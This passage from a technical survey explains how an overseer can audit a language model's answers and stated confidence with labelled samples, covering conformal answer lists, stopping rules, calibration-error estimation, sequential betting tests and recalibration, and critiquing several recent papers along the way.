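### Conformal calibration

An overseer may want a short list of answers that probably includes a right one, rather than a probability for a single answer. Conformal prediction is a general method for building such lists from labelled examples, and Mouzouni applies it to repeated sampling.

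1. Rank the answers to each of $n$ labelled questions by frequency among $K$ replies, as for the reliability level, breaking ties at random.
2. Record the rank of the first acceptable answer. It is 1 if the most frequent answer is acceptable, 2 if only the runner-up is, and so on.
3. Sort the $n$ ranks and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $M$, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the overseer will accept.
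4. For each new question, draw and rank $K$ replies in the same way and return the $M$ most frequent answers.

The procedure assumes that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable. If the overseer sorts the ranks of 99 labelled questions and one new one, the new question's rank is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest labelled rank. This holds however bad the model is, and even if the $K$ replies to a question depend on each other.

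For some questions, the model may never produce an acceptable answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that methods based on repeated sampling often assume this doesn't happen. Without that assumption, they can reach a coverage of $1-\alpha$ only if the correct answer appears among the samples for more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the calibration questions.

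Mouzouni deals with this by adding a "none of these" slot after the last observed answer. If no reply to a labelled question was acceptable, the question's rank is the position of that slot. When the threshold reaches the slot on a new question, the list carries a warning that the right answer may be missing.

Suppose an overseer has 99 labelled questions with ten replies each and sets $\alpha$ at 10%:

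| What happened on the labelled question | Questions | Recorded rank |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent answer was acceptable | 84 | 1 |
| Only the runner-up was acceptable | 7 | 2 |
| All ten replies gave the same wrong answer | 5 | 2 (the extra slot) |
| Only the third answer was acceptable | 1 | 3 |
| The replies gave two different answers, both wrong | 2 | 3 (the extra slot) |

The threshold $M$ is the 90th smallest rank. Of the ranks, 84 are 1 and 12 are 2, so $M$ is 2. If the model answers a new multiple-choice question with B seven times and C three times, the overseer gets the list B and C. If all ten replies are B, the extra slot takes second place on the list, so the overseer gets B with the flag.

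The reliability level in this example is 84/100, or 84%. This is also the highest coverage for which the most frequent answer is enough by itself, because the threshold at $\alpha$ = 16% would be 1. The level can overestimate or underestimate how often the most frequent answer is right, and Mouzouni calculates that a single calibration set gives an overestimate 40–47% of the time. The paper therefore also gives a 95% lower bound for each level, 1.5 to 8.5 points below it.

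### What the guarantee delivered

Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks, with ten replies per question and $\alpha$ set to 10%. HumanEval consists of programming problems, and the BigBench task consists of multiple-choice questions about film recommendations.

| Benchmark | Reliability level (lower bound) | $M$ | List has an acceptable answer | List has the flag | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
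| TruthfulQA | 96.8% (95.3%) | 1 | 97.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% (92.9%) | 1 | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% |
| MMLU | 83.4% (80.6%) | 2 | 83.8% | 88.6% | 2.0% |
| BigBench | 75.4% (68.9%) | 2 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% (61.4%) | 2 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 3.7% |

The last column shows the silent misses, where the list has no acceptable answer and no flag. The guarantee limits these to 10% on average, and the highest rate across all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark was 7.6%.

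The lists often fell short of 90% coverage. On HumanEval, GPT-4.1 failed to solve 27% of the problems in twenty attempts, so no list of its answers could have covered more than 73%. The limits were 79% on BigBench and 85% on MMLU, and coverage came close to the limit on all three benchmarks. Scores based on the answers' frequencies instead of their ranks gave almost the same coverage on MMLU.

The flag helps little with individual questions. When $M$ is 2, every unanimous question is flagged, because the extra slot comes right after the only answer. Unanimous questions made up 89% of MMLU. The unflagged questions were those on which the model had given at least two different answers.

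According to counts derived from the published shares, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all ten replies on 443 of the 500 MMLU test questions, and that answer was right on 372 of them (84%). On the other 57 questions, its most frequent answer was right 27 times (47%). Agreement therefore did predict correctness, but the replies were also unanimous on 71 of the 101 questions where the most frequent answer was wrong. On BigBench, 23 of 29 wrong answers were unanimous. An overseer who checked only the questions with some disagreement would have missed most of the errors.

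These counts are meaningful only if the replies are grouped without using their correctness. But on HumanEval, Mouzouni ran the code and grouped the replies by whether they passed the tests or by how they failed. On TruthfulQA, a language model judge sorted them into correct and incorrect. An overseer without tests or a judge could not have formed these groups.

The threshold can also be unstable when a model's accuracy is close to the target. Mouzouni randomly split the GSM8K questions into calibration and test sets 100 times for GPT-4.1-nano, which had a reliability level of 89.8%. In 82 splits the threshold was 1, and in the other 18 it was 2. A few labelled questions therefore determined whether all unanimous answers were flagged or none were. The reliability level varies much less between splits.

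### Coverage is an average

Coverage of 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower on hard ones. If 90% of the questions are easy and the lists cover 95% of them, overall coverage is still 90% even if the lists cover only 45% of the hard ones. Mouzouni notes that no method can guarantee the coverage for each individual question without further assumptions.

On MMLU, only 2% of all questions were silent misses, but all ten of these were among the 57 questions without a flag. An overseer who took the absence of a flag as a good sign would have found no acceptable answer in the lists for 18% of those questions. The guarantee limits the share of all questions that are both unflagged and wrong, not the error rate among the unflagged ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* similarly criticizes an earlier method for limiting the probability that a model both answers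 and is wrong, arguing that a user needs to know how often the model is right when it answers.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled questions. An overseer has only one set, which may give lower coverage. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labelled questions, a target of 90% and a continuous score, long-run coverage has about an 11% chance of falling below 85%. This chance shrinks as the number of labelled questions grows.

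### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

So far every question has had the same number of replies. According to Mouzouni, an overseer can stop sampling early on easy questions and keep the conformal guarantee as long as the labelled and new questions go through the same stopping rule and that rule does not use the labels.

Both conditions help keep the labelled questions exchangeable with new ones. Suppose an overseer draws 20 replies for each labelled question but only five for each new one. If each reply has a 0.1 probability of giving the right answer, that answer appears at least once in 20 replies 88% of the time, but in five replies only 41% of the time. The overseer would greatly overestimate how often the model's replies include the right answer in use, and would set the threshold too low.

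A stopping rule that uses the labels does similar damage. An overseer might stop sampling a labelled question as soon as the right answer takes the lead. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer takes the lead at some point in two thirds of cases, and the overseer records its rank as 1 in all of them. With a fixed eleven replies, the right answer would win only about 25% of the time. The overseer can't apply this stopping rule to a new question, because it requires knowing the right answer.

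The coverage guarantee doesn't require the stopping rule to certify anything, so an overseer could use CITE, a posterior threshold or a rough rule of thumb. Mouzouni's uncertified shortcut left coverage almost unchanged, but it used about ten replies per question, so it saved none compared with always drawing ten.

### Calibrating the stopping rule itself

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) had earlier used labels to choose the stopping rule. Their method builds a list of candidate answers one sample at a time. It discards a sample if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already on the list, and it stops when a confidence score for the whole list is high enough. Quality, similarity and list confidence each have a threshold, and the method uses labelled questions to determine which combinations of thresholds are safe.

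For each combination, the overseer tests the hypothesis that the finished list lacks an acceptable answer on more than a share $\epsilon$ of questions. Say $\epsilon$ is 10% and the list fails on 10 of 200 labelled questions. If the true failure rate were 10%, 10 or fewer failures would occur only 0.8% of the time. An overseer who tries five combinations and splits a total error probability of 5% equally among them tests each at the 1% level, so this combination passes.

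The result guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled questions, at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of new questions get a list with an acceptable answer. This is stronger than Mouzouni's guarantee, which averages over calibration sets, because the probability of an unlucky set is now at most $\delta$, but it is still an average over questions.

Quach and colleagues' method estimates quality from the probability of each sampled text, so a black-box overseer without access to those probabilities would need a substitute. Every combination may also fail the test, which is bound to happen if the model too rarely produces an acceptable answer. The overseer then has to reject the task or accept a higher failure rate.

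### When another query is worth making

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit query budget. Its method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle, must keep the average number of queries per question below a limit $B$. It also adds a fallback label, "everything else", which serves the same purpose as Mouzouni's extra slot. The aim is to use this label as rarely as possible.

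Their stopping rule follows from the missing mass, the probability that a new reply would bring an answer not yet seen. Each query lowers the missing mass on average, but by less and less. If one more query would lower it by 0.04 on one question and by 0.01 on another, the overseer gains by moving a query from the second question to the first. Under the best division of the budget, the expected reduction from another query is therefore about the same on every question, so the overseer should sample each question until that reduction falls to a common threshold.

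The overseer can estimate this gain from the number of answers seen exactly twice, $N_2$. An answer with probability $p$ is still missing after $t$ replies with probability $(1-p)^t$. The next reply finds it with probability $p$ and then removes $p$ from the missing mass. Summing over all answers gives

$$\text{expected gain} = \sum_j p_j^2(1-p_j)^t \approx \frac{2N_2}{t^2},$$

because the chance of seeing an answer exactly twice also contains the factor $p^2$. The ten replies used earlier, in which six meanings appeared 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, have two meanings that appeared twice. The estimated gain from an eleventh reply is 4/100, or 0.04. The true value for eight equally likely meanings is 0.033.

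Noorani and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to set the common threshold so that the average number of queries stays within $B$, and the other part for conformal calibration. Each sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and the fallback gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The list includes everything with a score up to a calibrated limit. As that limit rises, the fallback is added only after the sampled answers, and it is added first for the questions with the most estimated missing mass. The derivation assumes that the model's answers follow the true distribution of correct answers, which isn't true of any real model. The assumption affects only how efficient the lists are, and the coverage guarantee holds without it.

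The printed algorithm for the stopping rule has the inequality reversed, so it would stop when the estimated gain from another query is large. Even with the inequality corrected, the rule can stop too early. After a single reply, no answer can have appeared twice, so the estimated gain is zero and the rule would stop. The same happens if ten replies give ten different answers, although the estimated missing mass is then 1. Requiring a minimum number of replies prevents the rule from stopping after one reply, and also checking the missing mass prevents it from stopping when every answer is different. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both the gain and the missing mass are hard to estimate from very few queries.

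In their tests, the method used the fallback less often than Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, a later variant of it, with the same average number of queries:

| Task | Target coverage | Query Oracle | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing code | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

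The percentages under the three methods are the shares of lists that included the fallback. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the two older ones were not designed to use a fallback and the researchers had to add it. The results also varied a lot between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 14 points for the new method on GSM8K. The models, Llama-3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, are far weaker than current ones.

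The score for the fallback fixes one fault in Mouzouni's flag. Ten identical replies have an estimated missing mass of zero, so a unanimous question is now the last to get a warning instead of one of the first. This works as long as few unanimous answers are wrong. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer ten times on 14% of the test questions. With a target of 90%, leaving all unanimous questions unflagged would exceed the permitted 10% of silent misses, so the calibrated limit would rise to 2 and every list would include the fallback.

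No other score based only on counts would do better on such data, because any such score treats all unanimous questions alike. The overseer would have to flag all of them, flag some at random or miss too many errors. Stated confidence can differ between two questions with identical counts, and the conformal guarantee holds for any score that the overseer computes the same way for every question. An overseer could therefore use the same procedure to calibrate a score that combines agreement and stated confidence, and flag only the unanimous answers with the lowest stated confidence. How many flags this would save depends on how well the model's stated confidence separates right from wrong unanimous answers, which neither Mouzouni nor Del and colleagues measured.

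## How many labelled answers an audit of confidence needs

Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to some of its answers, and the overseer fears that only 90% of such answers are right. The overseer collects a sample of these answers and labels each as right or wrong. They allow at most a 5% chance of rejecting the 95% figure if it is correct, and at most a 5% chance of accepting it if the true accuracy is 90%.

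With a fixed number of labels, the usual normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95\times0.05}+1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}}{0.95-0.90}\right)^2 \approx 290,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The overseer rejects the claim if at least 21 of the 290 answers are wrong.

Wald's test usually needs about half as many labels. Each wrong answer doubles the likelihood ratio of 90% accuracy to 95%, because errors are twice as common at 90%. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, so it takes about 13 right answers to cancel one error. The test ends in favor of the model after 55 right answers in a row and against it after five wrong ones in a row. By Wald's approximation, the test takes 128 labels on average if the model's accuracy is 90% and 159 if it is 95%. The average is highest, at about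 230, when accuracy is about 92.8%.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A fixed test of 95% against 92.5% takes about 1,000 labels, and a test of 95% against 94% takes about 5,600. All these labels have to come from answers with a stated confidence of 95%. If the model states 95% on a fifth of its questions, the overseer has to run about 1,450 questions to find 290 such answers, but only has to label those 290.

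### When no errors turn up

For some uses the overseer wants to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row is $(1-q)^n$. At $q$ = 1% this falls below 5% after 299 answers, so an overseer who finds no errors in 299 answers can conclude, at the 5% level, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 answers without an error. As a rule of thumb, $n$ answers without an error put the error rate below $3/n$.

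A good model can easily fail this test, which requires 299 answers without an error. A model with a 0.5% error rate, half the permitted rate, fails 78% of the time, and one with a 0.1% error rate still fails about a quarter of the time. A plan that tolerates one error needs 473 labels, and the overseer has to choose it beforehand. If the overseer instead starts with 299 labels and extends to 473 after a single error, a model with a 1% error rate passes 7.6% of the time.

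An e-process avoids this problem. The overseer can bet against an error rate of 1% or more with a stake tuned to a rate of 0.1%, so that each right answer multiplies the capital by 0.999/0.99 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1. The capital reaches \$20 after 332 answers if all of them are right, or after 587 if one is wrong. The overseer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many errors to tolerate.

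All these counts assume correct labels. If a language model judge approves 38% of wrong answers, the lowest rate in Mouzouni's tests, an overseer who sees it approve all 299 answers in a sample can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. At the highest rate, 94%, that limit rises to about 17%.

### Measuring the whole calibration curve

A model states many confidences, and each may be wrong by a different amount. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines as

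$$\text{ECE} = E\big[\,\big|P(\text{right}\mid Z) - Z\big|\,\big],$$

where $Z$ is the confidence. If a model says 95% on half its answers and is right on 90% of those, and says 70% on the other half and is right on 73% of those, its ECE is (5 + 3)/2, or 4 points.

When confidences can take any value, the overseer rarely sees the same one twice. The usual solution is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

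$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Binning can make the calibration error look too small. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a stated confidence of 92% and are right 97% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 98% and are right 93% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so its measured error is zero, although each stated confidence is off by 5 points.

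Chance has the opposite effect. Accuracy in a small bin rarely matches the true probability, and the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a positive error. Consider a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to 95%, and an audit with 1,000 labels:

| Bins | Labels per bin | Average measured ECE (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.7 points |
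| 100 | 10 | 6.0 points |

Fewer bins reduce this bias but hide more real errors. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of labels. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a test based on the uncorrected estimate rejects well-calibrated models too often.

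Squared errors are easier to correct than absolute ones. Write $r_i$ for the residual of answer $i$, which is 1 minus the confidence if the answer is right and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. A bin's squared gap is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_i r_i\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_i r_i^2 + \frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i\neq j} r_i r_j.$$

The first sum adds up the squared residuals, so it is positive even for a calibrated model. The second adds up products of residuals from different answers, and it averages zero if the model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the first sum and keeps the second. It also gives a case where the uncorrected estimate is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one.

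A low expected calibration error (ECE) isn't enough to call a model calibrated. When the researchers applied their test to image classifiers, it rejected the hypothesis of calibration for one with a measured ECE of 0.62% but not for another with 1.13%.

### How fast the error shrinks

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) calculates how precisely an overseer can estimate the ECE from $m$ labels. The precision depends on the model's error rate $\varepsilon$ and on a limit $L$ on how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change. With $L = 1$, the gap can change by at most 1 percentage point between 90% and 91% confidence.

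For questions drawn at random, the typical error of the best method is of the order

$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This rate comes from the trade-off between few bins and many. With $B$ bins of equal width, the gap can vary by up to $L/B$ within a bin, and chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The two terms are equal when $B = (L^2m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$. An error rate of 5%, $L = 1$ and 1,000 labels give 27 bins and a rate of 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The proof that no method does better holds only up to a logarithmic factor.

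If the overseer can choose the confidence levels at which to label answers, Wang gives a much better rate,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{m}},$$

which is 0.007 in the same example. An overseer can't ask for a question on which the model will say 83%, but can collect many replies with their confidences and then decide which to label.

Both rates omit constant factors, so 3.7 and 0.7 points are not error bars. The rates are better for predicting how the number of labels needed grows as the target error shrinks. To halve the error, the overseer needs eight times as many labels on randomly sampled answers, or four times as many on chosen answers if the second rate holds.

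Under these rates, better models are also harder to audit. Knowing the ECE to within 2 points is useful for a model that errs 20% of the time but much less useful for one that errs 1% of the time. If the overseer wants to know the ECE to within half the error rate, the first formula gives 3,200 labels at an error rate of 5% and 80,000 at 1%.

The opening example shows how much the constants can matter. Wang concludes that a gap as large as the error rate becomes detectable at around $1/\varepsilon$ labels. For a gap of 5 points at an error rate of 5%, that is 20 labels, but the fixed test needed 290 and Wald's test more than 120. Wang sets the constant to 1 and treats the first rate as a floor below which differences are noise. Typical claimed improvements fall below it on 7 of 11 benchmarks, but a different constant could change that count considerably.

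The paper also claims that the number of labelled answers needed to audit a chain of steps grows exponentially with its length, so that ten steps with $L = 2$ would need 1,024 times as many as one. This calculation multiplies the upper limits on $L$ for each step, which gives the largest value $L$ could have for the whole chain. The actual value may be much smaller. An overseer who labels only final answers can also audit the chain as if it were a single model.

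### What labels add to confidence

Wang claims that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration". In the proof, Wang compares two worlds in which the model writes exactly the same replies, but its confidences are correct in one and far off in the other. A method that uses only the replies must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is badly wrong in at least one. Using another language model as a judge doesn't help if the judge is also given only questions and replies.

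The argument is sound for an overseer who knows nothing about the model or the subject. It generalizes the earlier point about the model that always answers 43. The printed version uses a gap of 1, which is impossible for a model with 95% confidence, but the argument works equally well if that model is always wrong.

The result is about the worst case, and only about the size of the calibration error. Confidence can still help find mistakes: in Wang's data, higher confidence went with higher accuracy for three models on MMLU, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95.

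Wang also reports that confidence usually didn't correlate significantly with the size of the calibration gap, and takes this as support for the theorem. But the correlations are across bins, and there were often very few bins. A correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which appears several times in the results, is what three bins would give. So few points can't show that a relationship is absent. Between 77% and 92% of the confidences were above 0.99. Wang also took the confidences from token probabilities, so the correlations might differ for confidences that a model states in words.

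### Does choosing what to label help?

The faster rate is less well supported. Wang's strategy uses half the labels to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each of many confidence levels. Once the overseer knows the direction, it no longer has to estimate an absolute value and can use the remaining labels to compute a simple average. The proof assumes that the direction stays unclear only over a narrow range of confidences, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can change only at a limited rate.

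But a limit on how fast the gap changes still allows it to stay near zero over a wide range. With 1,000 labels, an error rate of 5% and $L = 1$, the strategy uses about 141 levels with three or four labels each. The standard error at each level is then about 12 points, so the direction of the gap is unclear wherever the measured gap is below 24 points, which could be everywhere for a reasonably calibrated model. The proof therefore doesn't establish the rate for such models, which are the ones an overseer would most like to certify.

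Wang's results on MMLU fit the rate, but they have a simpler explanation. With 2,000 chosen labels, the error was between 0.8 and 0.9 points for all three models, whatever their value of $L$. Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.84, and its ECE equalled the difference, 0.12. The other two models show the same match, so all three were overconfident at nearly every confidence level. In that case the ECE is just average confidence minus accuracy, and an overseer can estimate it without choosing which questions to label. The standard error of accuracy from 2,000 random questions is 0.8 to 1.0 points for these models, about the same as the error Wang measured.

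A consistently overconfident model may need fewer labelled answers to audit. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that to estimate the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the overseer doesn't need the exact accuracy at each confidence level, only whether it is above or below that level. A separate batch of labelled answers can be used to determine this direction. Bias comes only from levels where the direction is wrong, in proportion to the size of the gap there. Small gaps are the hardest to classify, so mistakes tend to occur where they add the least bias.

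### Earlier work on testing calibration

An overseer may only need to know whether a model is miscalibrated, not by how much. Here $\delta$ is the smallest miscalibration worth detecting or, in Wang's case, the precision of the estimate.

| Source | What the labels have to establish | Main assumption | Labels needed, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T-Cal* | Whether the ECE is zero or at least $\delta$ | Gap changes at a limited rate, confidences spread fairly evenly | $1/\delta^{2.5}$ |
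| Hu and colleagues | Whether the distance to calibration is zero or at least $\delta$ | No limit on how fast the gap changes | $1/\delta^2$ |
| Wang, random questions | The ECE to within about $\delta$ | Gap changes at a limited rate, confidences concentrated near $1-\varepsilon$ | $L\varepsilon/\delta^3$ |
| Wang, chosen confidences | The ECE to within about $\delta$ | Direction of the gap clear almost everywhere | $\varepsilon/\delta^2$ |

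The first and third rows are compatible because detecting a calibration error is easier than measuring it. The *T-Cal* rate does not include the model's error rate. It assumes that confidences are spread over the whole range, but an accurate model's confidences cluster near 100%, where correctness varies less from answer to answer.

In *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) measure the distance to calibration instead of the ECE. This distance is roughly the average amount by which the confidences would have to change to become calibrated. The ECE can change a lot when the confidences barely change. Suppose a model says 50% on every question and is right half the time, which is perfect calibration. If it now says 50.1% on the questions it gets right and 49.9% on the others, its ECE rises from 0 to 49.9 points, while its distance to calibration is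 only 0.1 points.

To estimate this distance up to a constant factor, they give each confidence level a weight between −1 and 1 and find the weights that make the average weighted residual as large as possible. The weights may change no faster than the confidence itself, so neighboring confidences get similar weights and the method needs no bins. They also prove that testing several binned versions of the ECE takes at least about $1/\delta^{2.5}$ labels, so the number of labels an overseer needs depends on the choice of measure. Their basic test is right with probability two thirds, and to do better the overseer has to repeat it with new labels and take a majority vote.

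An audit of the ECE itself has to assume some limit on how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence changes as confidence varies. *T-Cal* proves that if accuracy can swing above and below confidence arbitrarily fast, no test can reliably detect the miscalibration from a finite number of labels.

An overseer who sees only text can mostly avoid this difficulty. A stated confidence is a whole number from 0 to 100, and agreement among ten replies has at most ten values. Each value can be its own bin, so no errors cancel within bins and $L$ no longer matters. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) says that estimating the ECE with $B$ bins takes on the order of $B/\delta^2$ labels. If a model uses ten different confidences and has an error rate of 5%, the noise term in Wang's calculation gives about 5,000 labels for a precision of 1 point, while the general rate with $L = 1$ gives 50,000. Both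 figures omit constants.

### Testing calibration one label at a time

The overseer can also test calibration sequentially. Arnold and colleagues designed their tests for forecasts that give a whole distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. After each outcome, the overseer computes the probability that the forecast gave to values below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the overseer can test calibration by betting that the spread is uneven.

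A weather forecaster might plan to check a new model after a year. If its forecasts are too warm for six months and too cold for the next six, the errors may cancel and the final test may find nothing. An e-process can reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated during the first six months, as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

For answers that are right or wrong, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the corresponding bet. If the model states a confidence $P$ and the overseer believes the true probability is $q$, the capital is multiplied by

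$$\frac{q}{P}\ \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-P}\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

If the stated confidence is correct, the expected multiplier is $P\cdot\frac{q}{P} + (1-P)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-P} = 1$. With $P$ at 0.95 and $q$ at 0.90, the multiplier is 0.947 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, the same as in Wald's test. If the accuracy is 90%, the capital reaches \$20 after about 145 labels on average.

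The advantage is that $P$ can differ from one answer to the next. An error at a stated 99% multiplies the capital by 5 if the overseer believes the true accuracy is 95%, and an error at a stated 80% multiplies it by 1.5 if the overseer believes the true accuracy is 70%. Every label updates the same capital, so the overseer can test the whole range of confidences without waiting for 290 answers at each level.

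The difficulty is choosing $q$. If the overseer always bets on 90% when the model's stated confidence is 95%, and the accuracy is really 94%, the capital shrinks by about 0.9% per label even though the model is overconfident. Henzi and colleagues therefore learn $q$ from the earlier labels using isotonic regression, which fits a curve of accuracy against confidence that never falls. Any rule is valid if it sets $q$ before the overseer sees the label. Their method starts with $q$ = 0.5, so a first right answer at 95% cuts the capital almost in half. An overseer could lose less by starting with $q$ close to the stated confidence.

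If a model states 100% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong, the capital becomes infinite and the test rejects calibration at once. This is logically correct, but a single mislabelled answer would have the same effect. To avoid this, the overseer can decide beforehand to treat 100% as, say, 99.5%, though the test then applies to the adjusted confidences.

The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares expected and observed errors in bins, usually ten. On predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, Henzi and colleagues found that reasonable choices of bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same set of predictions, so an analyst could have picked bins to get either verdict. Their own test avoids this choice, but in their simulations it was less likely to detect a given miscalibration. Its result also depends on the order of the answers, so trying several orders and reporting the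 most favorable is invalid. The overseer can average the capital over different orders if the answers are independent and the number of labels is fixed.

Multiplying the bets is also generally invalid when outcomes arrive more than one forecast later, as *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out. If a model makes fifty predictions that all depend on next month's inflation figure, a single surprise can make all fifty wrong, even if each confidence was reasonable when stated. Independently drawn questions with settled answers don't have this problem.

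### Deciding whether to adopt a corrected score

Once an audit finds that a score is miscalibrated, the overseer may want to correct it, for example by reading every 90% as 80%. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called RADAR (Repair, Adopt, and Diagnose After Recalibration), which requires separate evidence that the correction helps.

The confidence scores are judged by squared error. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 has an error of $0.1^2$, or 0.01, and a wrong one has an error of $0.9^2$, or 0.81. If 80% of the answers are right, the average error is 0.17 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.8, so correcting the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 is an improvement.

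To test this, the overseer labels new questions and computes for each question $j$ the corrected score's squared error minus the original's, $D_j$. Starting with \$1, the overseer bets that the difference is negative:

$$E = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right), \qquad s \in \{0.05,\ 0.1,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.9\}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest difference possible. If the correction never changes a score by more than $d$, then $B = d(2-d)$, which is 0.19 in the example. The five values of $s$ spread the money over different stakes. With $H$ candidate corrections, the overseer adopts one only if that correction's capital reaches $H/\alpha$, so the chance of adopting a correction that doesn't lower the squared error is at most $\alpha$. Dey and colleagues state this for a number of questions fixed in advance. Because the questions are independent, Ville's inequality gives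 the same bound when the overseer checks after each question.

In the example, a right answer multiplies the capital at $s$ = 0.5 by 0.92 and a wrong one by 1.45. With one candidate and α at 5%, the capital reaches \$20 after about 470 questions if exactly 80% of the answers are right. Showing that the original 90% is wrong takes about 70 questions with a well-chosen bet. Justifying the correction takes more because 0.8 has a lower squared error than 0.9 only if the accuracy is below 85%, so the overseer has to distinguish 80% from 85% rather than from 90%.

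Dey and colleagues replayed the decision on 47,400 allocations of stored questions. The betting test adopted a candidate with lower squared error on held-out questions in 42.95% of the allocations. A one-sided empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates a safety margin from the observed variance, did so in 15.09%. The researchers estimated no false adoptions on the held-out questions. The original scores were based on token probabilities, and most of the adopted candidates were separate predictors that used additional features of the answers. An overseer with only text could use the same test, but the adoption rate may differ from 42.95%.

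A candidate correction may need no labels from the new population. Dey and colleagues train a probe, a model that predicts whether an answer is right, on questions labelled earlier. They run it on unlabelled new questions and fit a rising curve from the original score to the probe's predictions. In six tests with a change of difficulty, task or subject, this lowered the squared error by 4.9–16.4% compared with a curve fitted to the old labels. The method fails if the probe is biased in the same direction across all answers with a given score, and adding unlabelled questions doesn't help. In one simulation, a biased probe ranked the worse of two scores higher, and using labels reversed the ranking. The overseer therefore still needs new labels to decide whether to adopt the correction.

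Lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. In one experiment, the rule was to accept answers with a score of at least 0.9 and review the rest. Recalibration lowered the highest score among Qwen's answers from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

### Errors inside a calibrated score

A confidence score can pass every test of calibration and still fail to flag errors that anyone familiar with the questions could predict. Dey and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 80% of the questions right, and on the other 20% it always confuses minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but because every answer has the same score, no recalibration can separate the errors from the correct answers.

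No number of labels would reveal a fault in the calibration unless the overseer looks at the questions and separates out the unit conversions. If the overseer suspects the conversions and labels only those, a bet that the accuracy is 50% multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 with each wrong answer, so four wrong answers are enough to pass \$20.

When the overseer has no particular suspicion, RADAR compares residuals between pairs of similar questions. In the example, the residual is −0.8 on conversions and +0.2 on everything else. Two conversions give a product of 0.64, two other questions give 0.04, and a mixed pair gives −0.16. Averaged over all pairs, the products cancel exactly:

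$$0.04\times0.64 + 0.64\times0.04 - 0.32\times0.16 = 0.$$

If the similarity measure gives mixed pairs a weight of 0 and other pairs a weight of 1, the average is 0.051, and the test will detect it with enough questions. But the measure has to reflect the relevant difference. One based on question length might miss the conversions altogether, so a test that finds nothing doesn't rule out a hidden pattern. In seven simulations with calibrated scores and a 5% limit, the test gave a false alarm between 4.9% and 5.9% of the time. *Bet on Features* (2026) uses bets to look for such patterns sequentially in quantile forecasts.

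Auditing a rare group separately can require drawing many questions. For a topic that makes up 5% of randomly drawn questions, the overseer has to draw about 5,800 to get 290 on that topic. If the overseer can recognize the topic from the question, only those 290 need labels.

### Counting questions instead of answers

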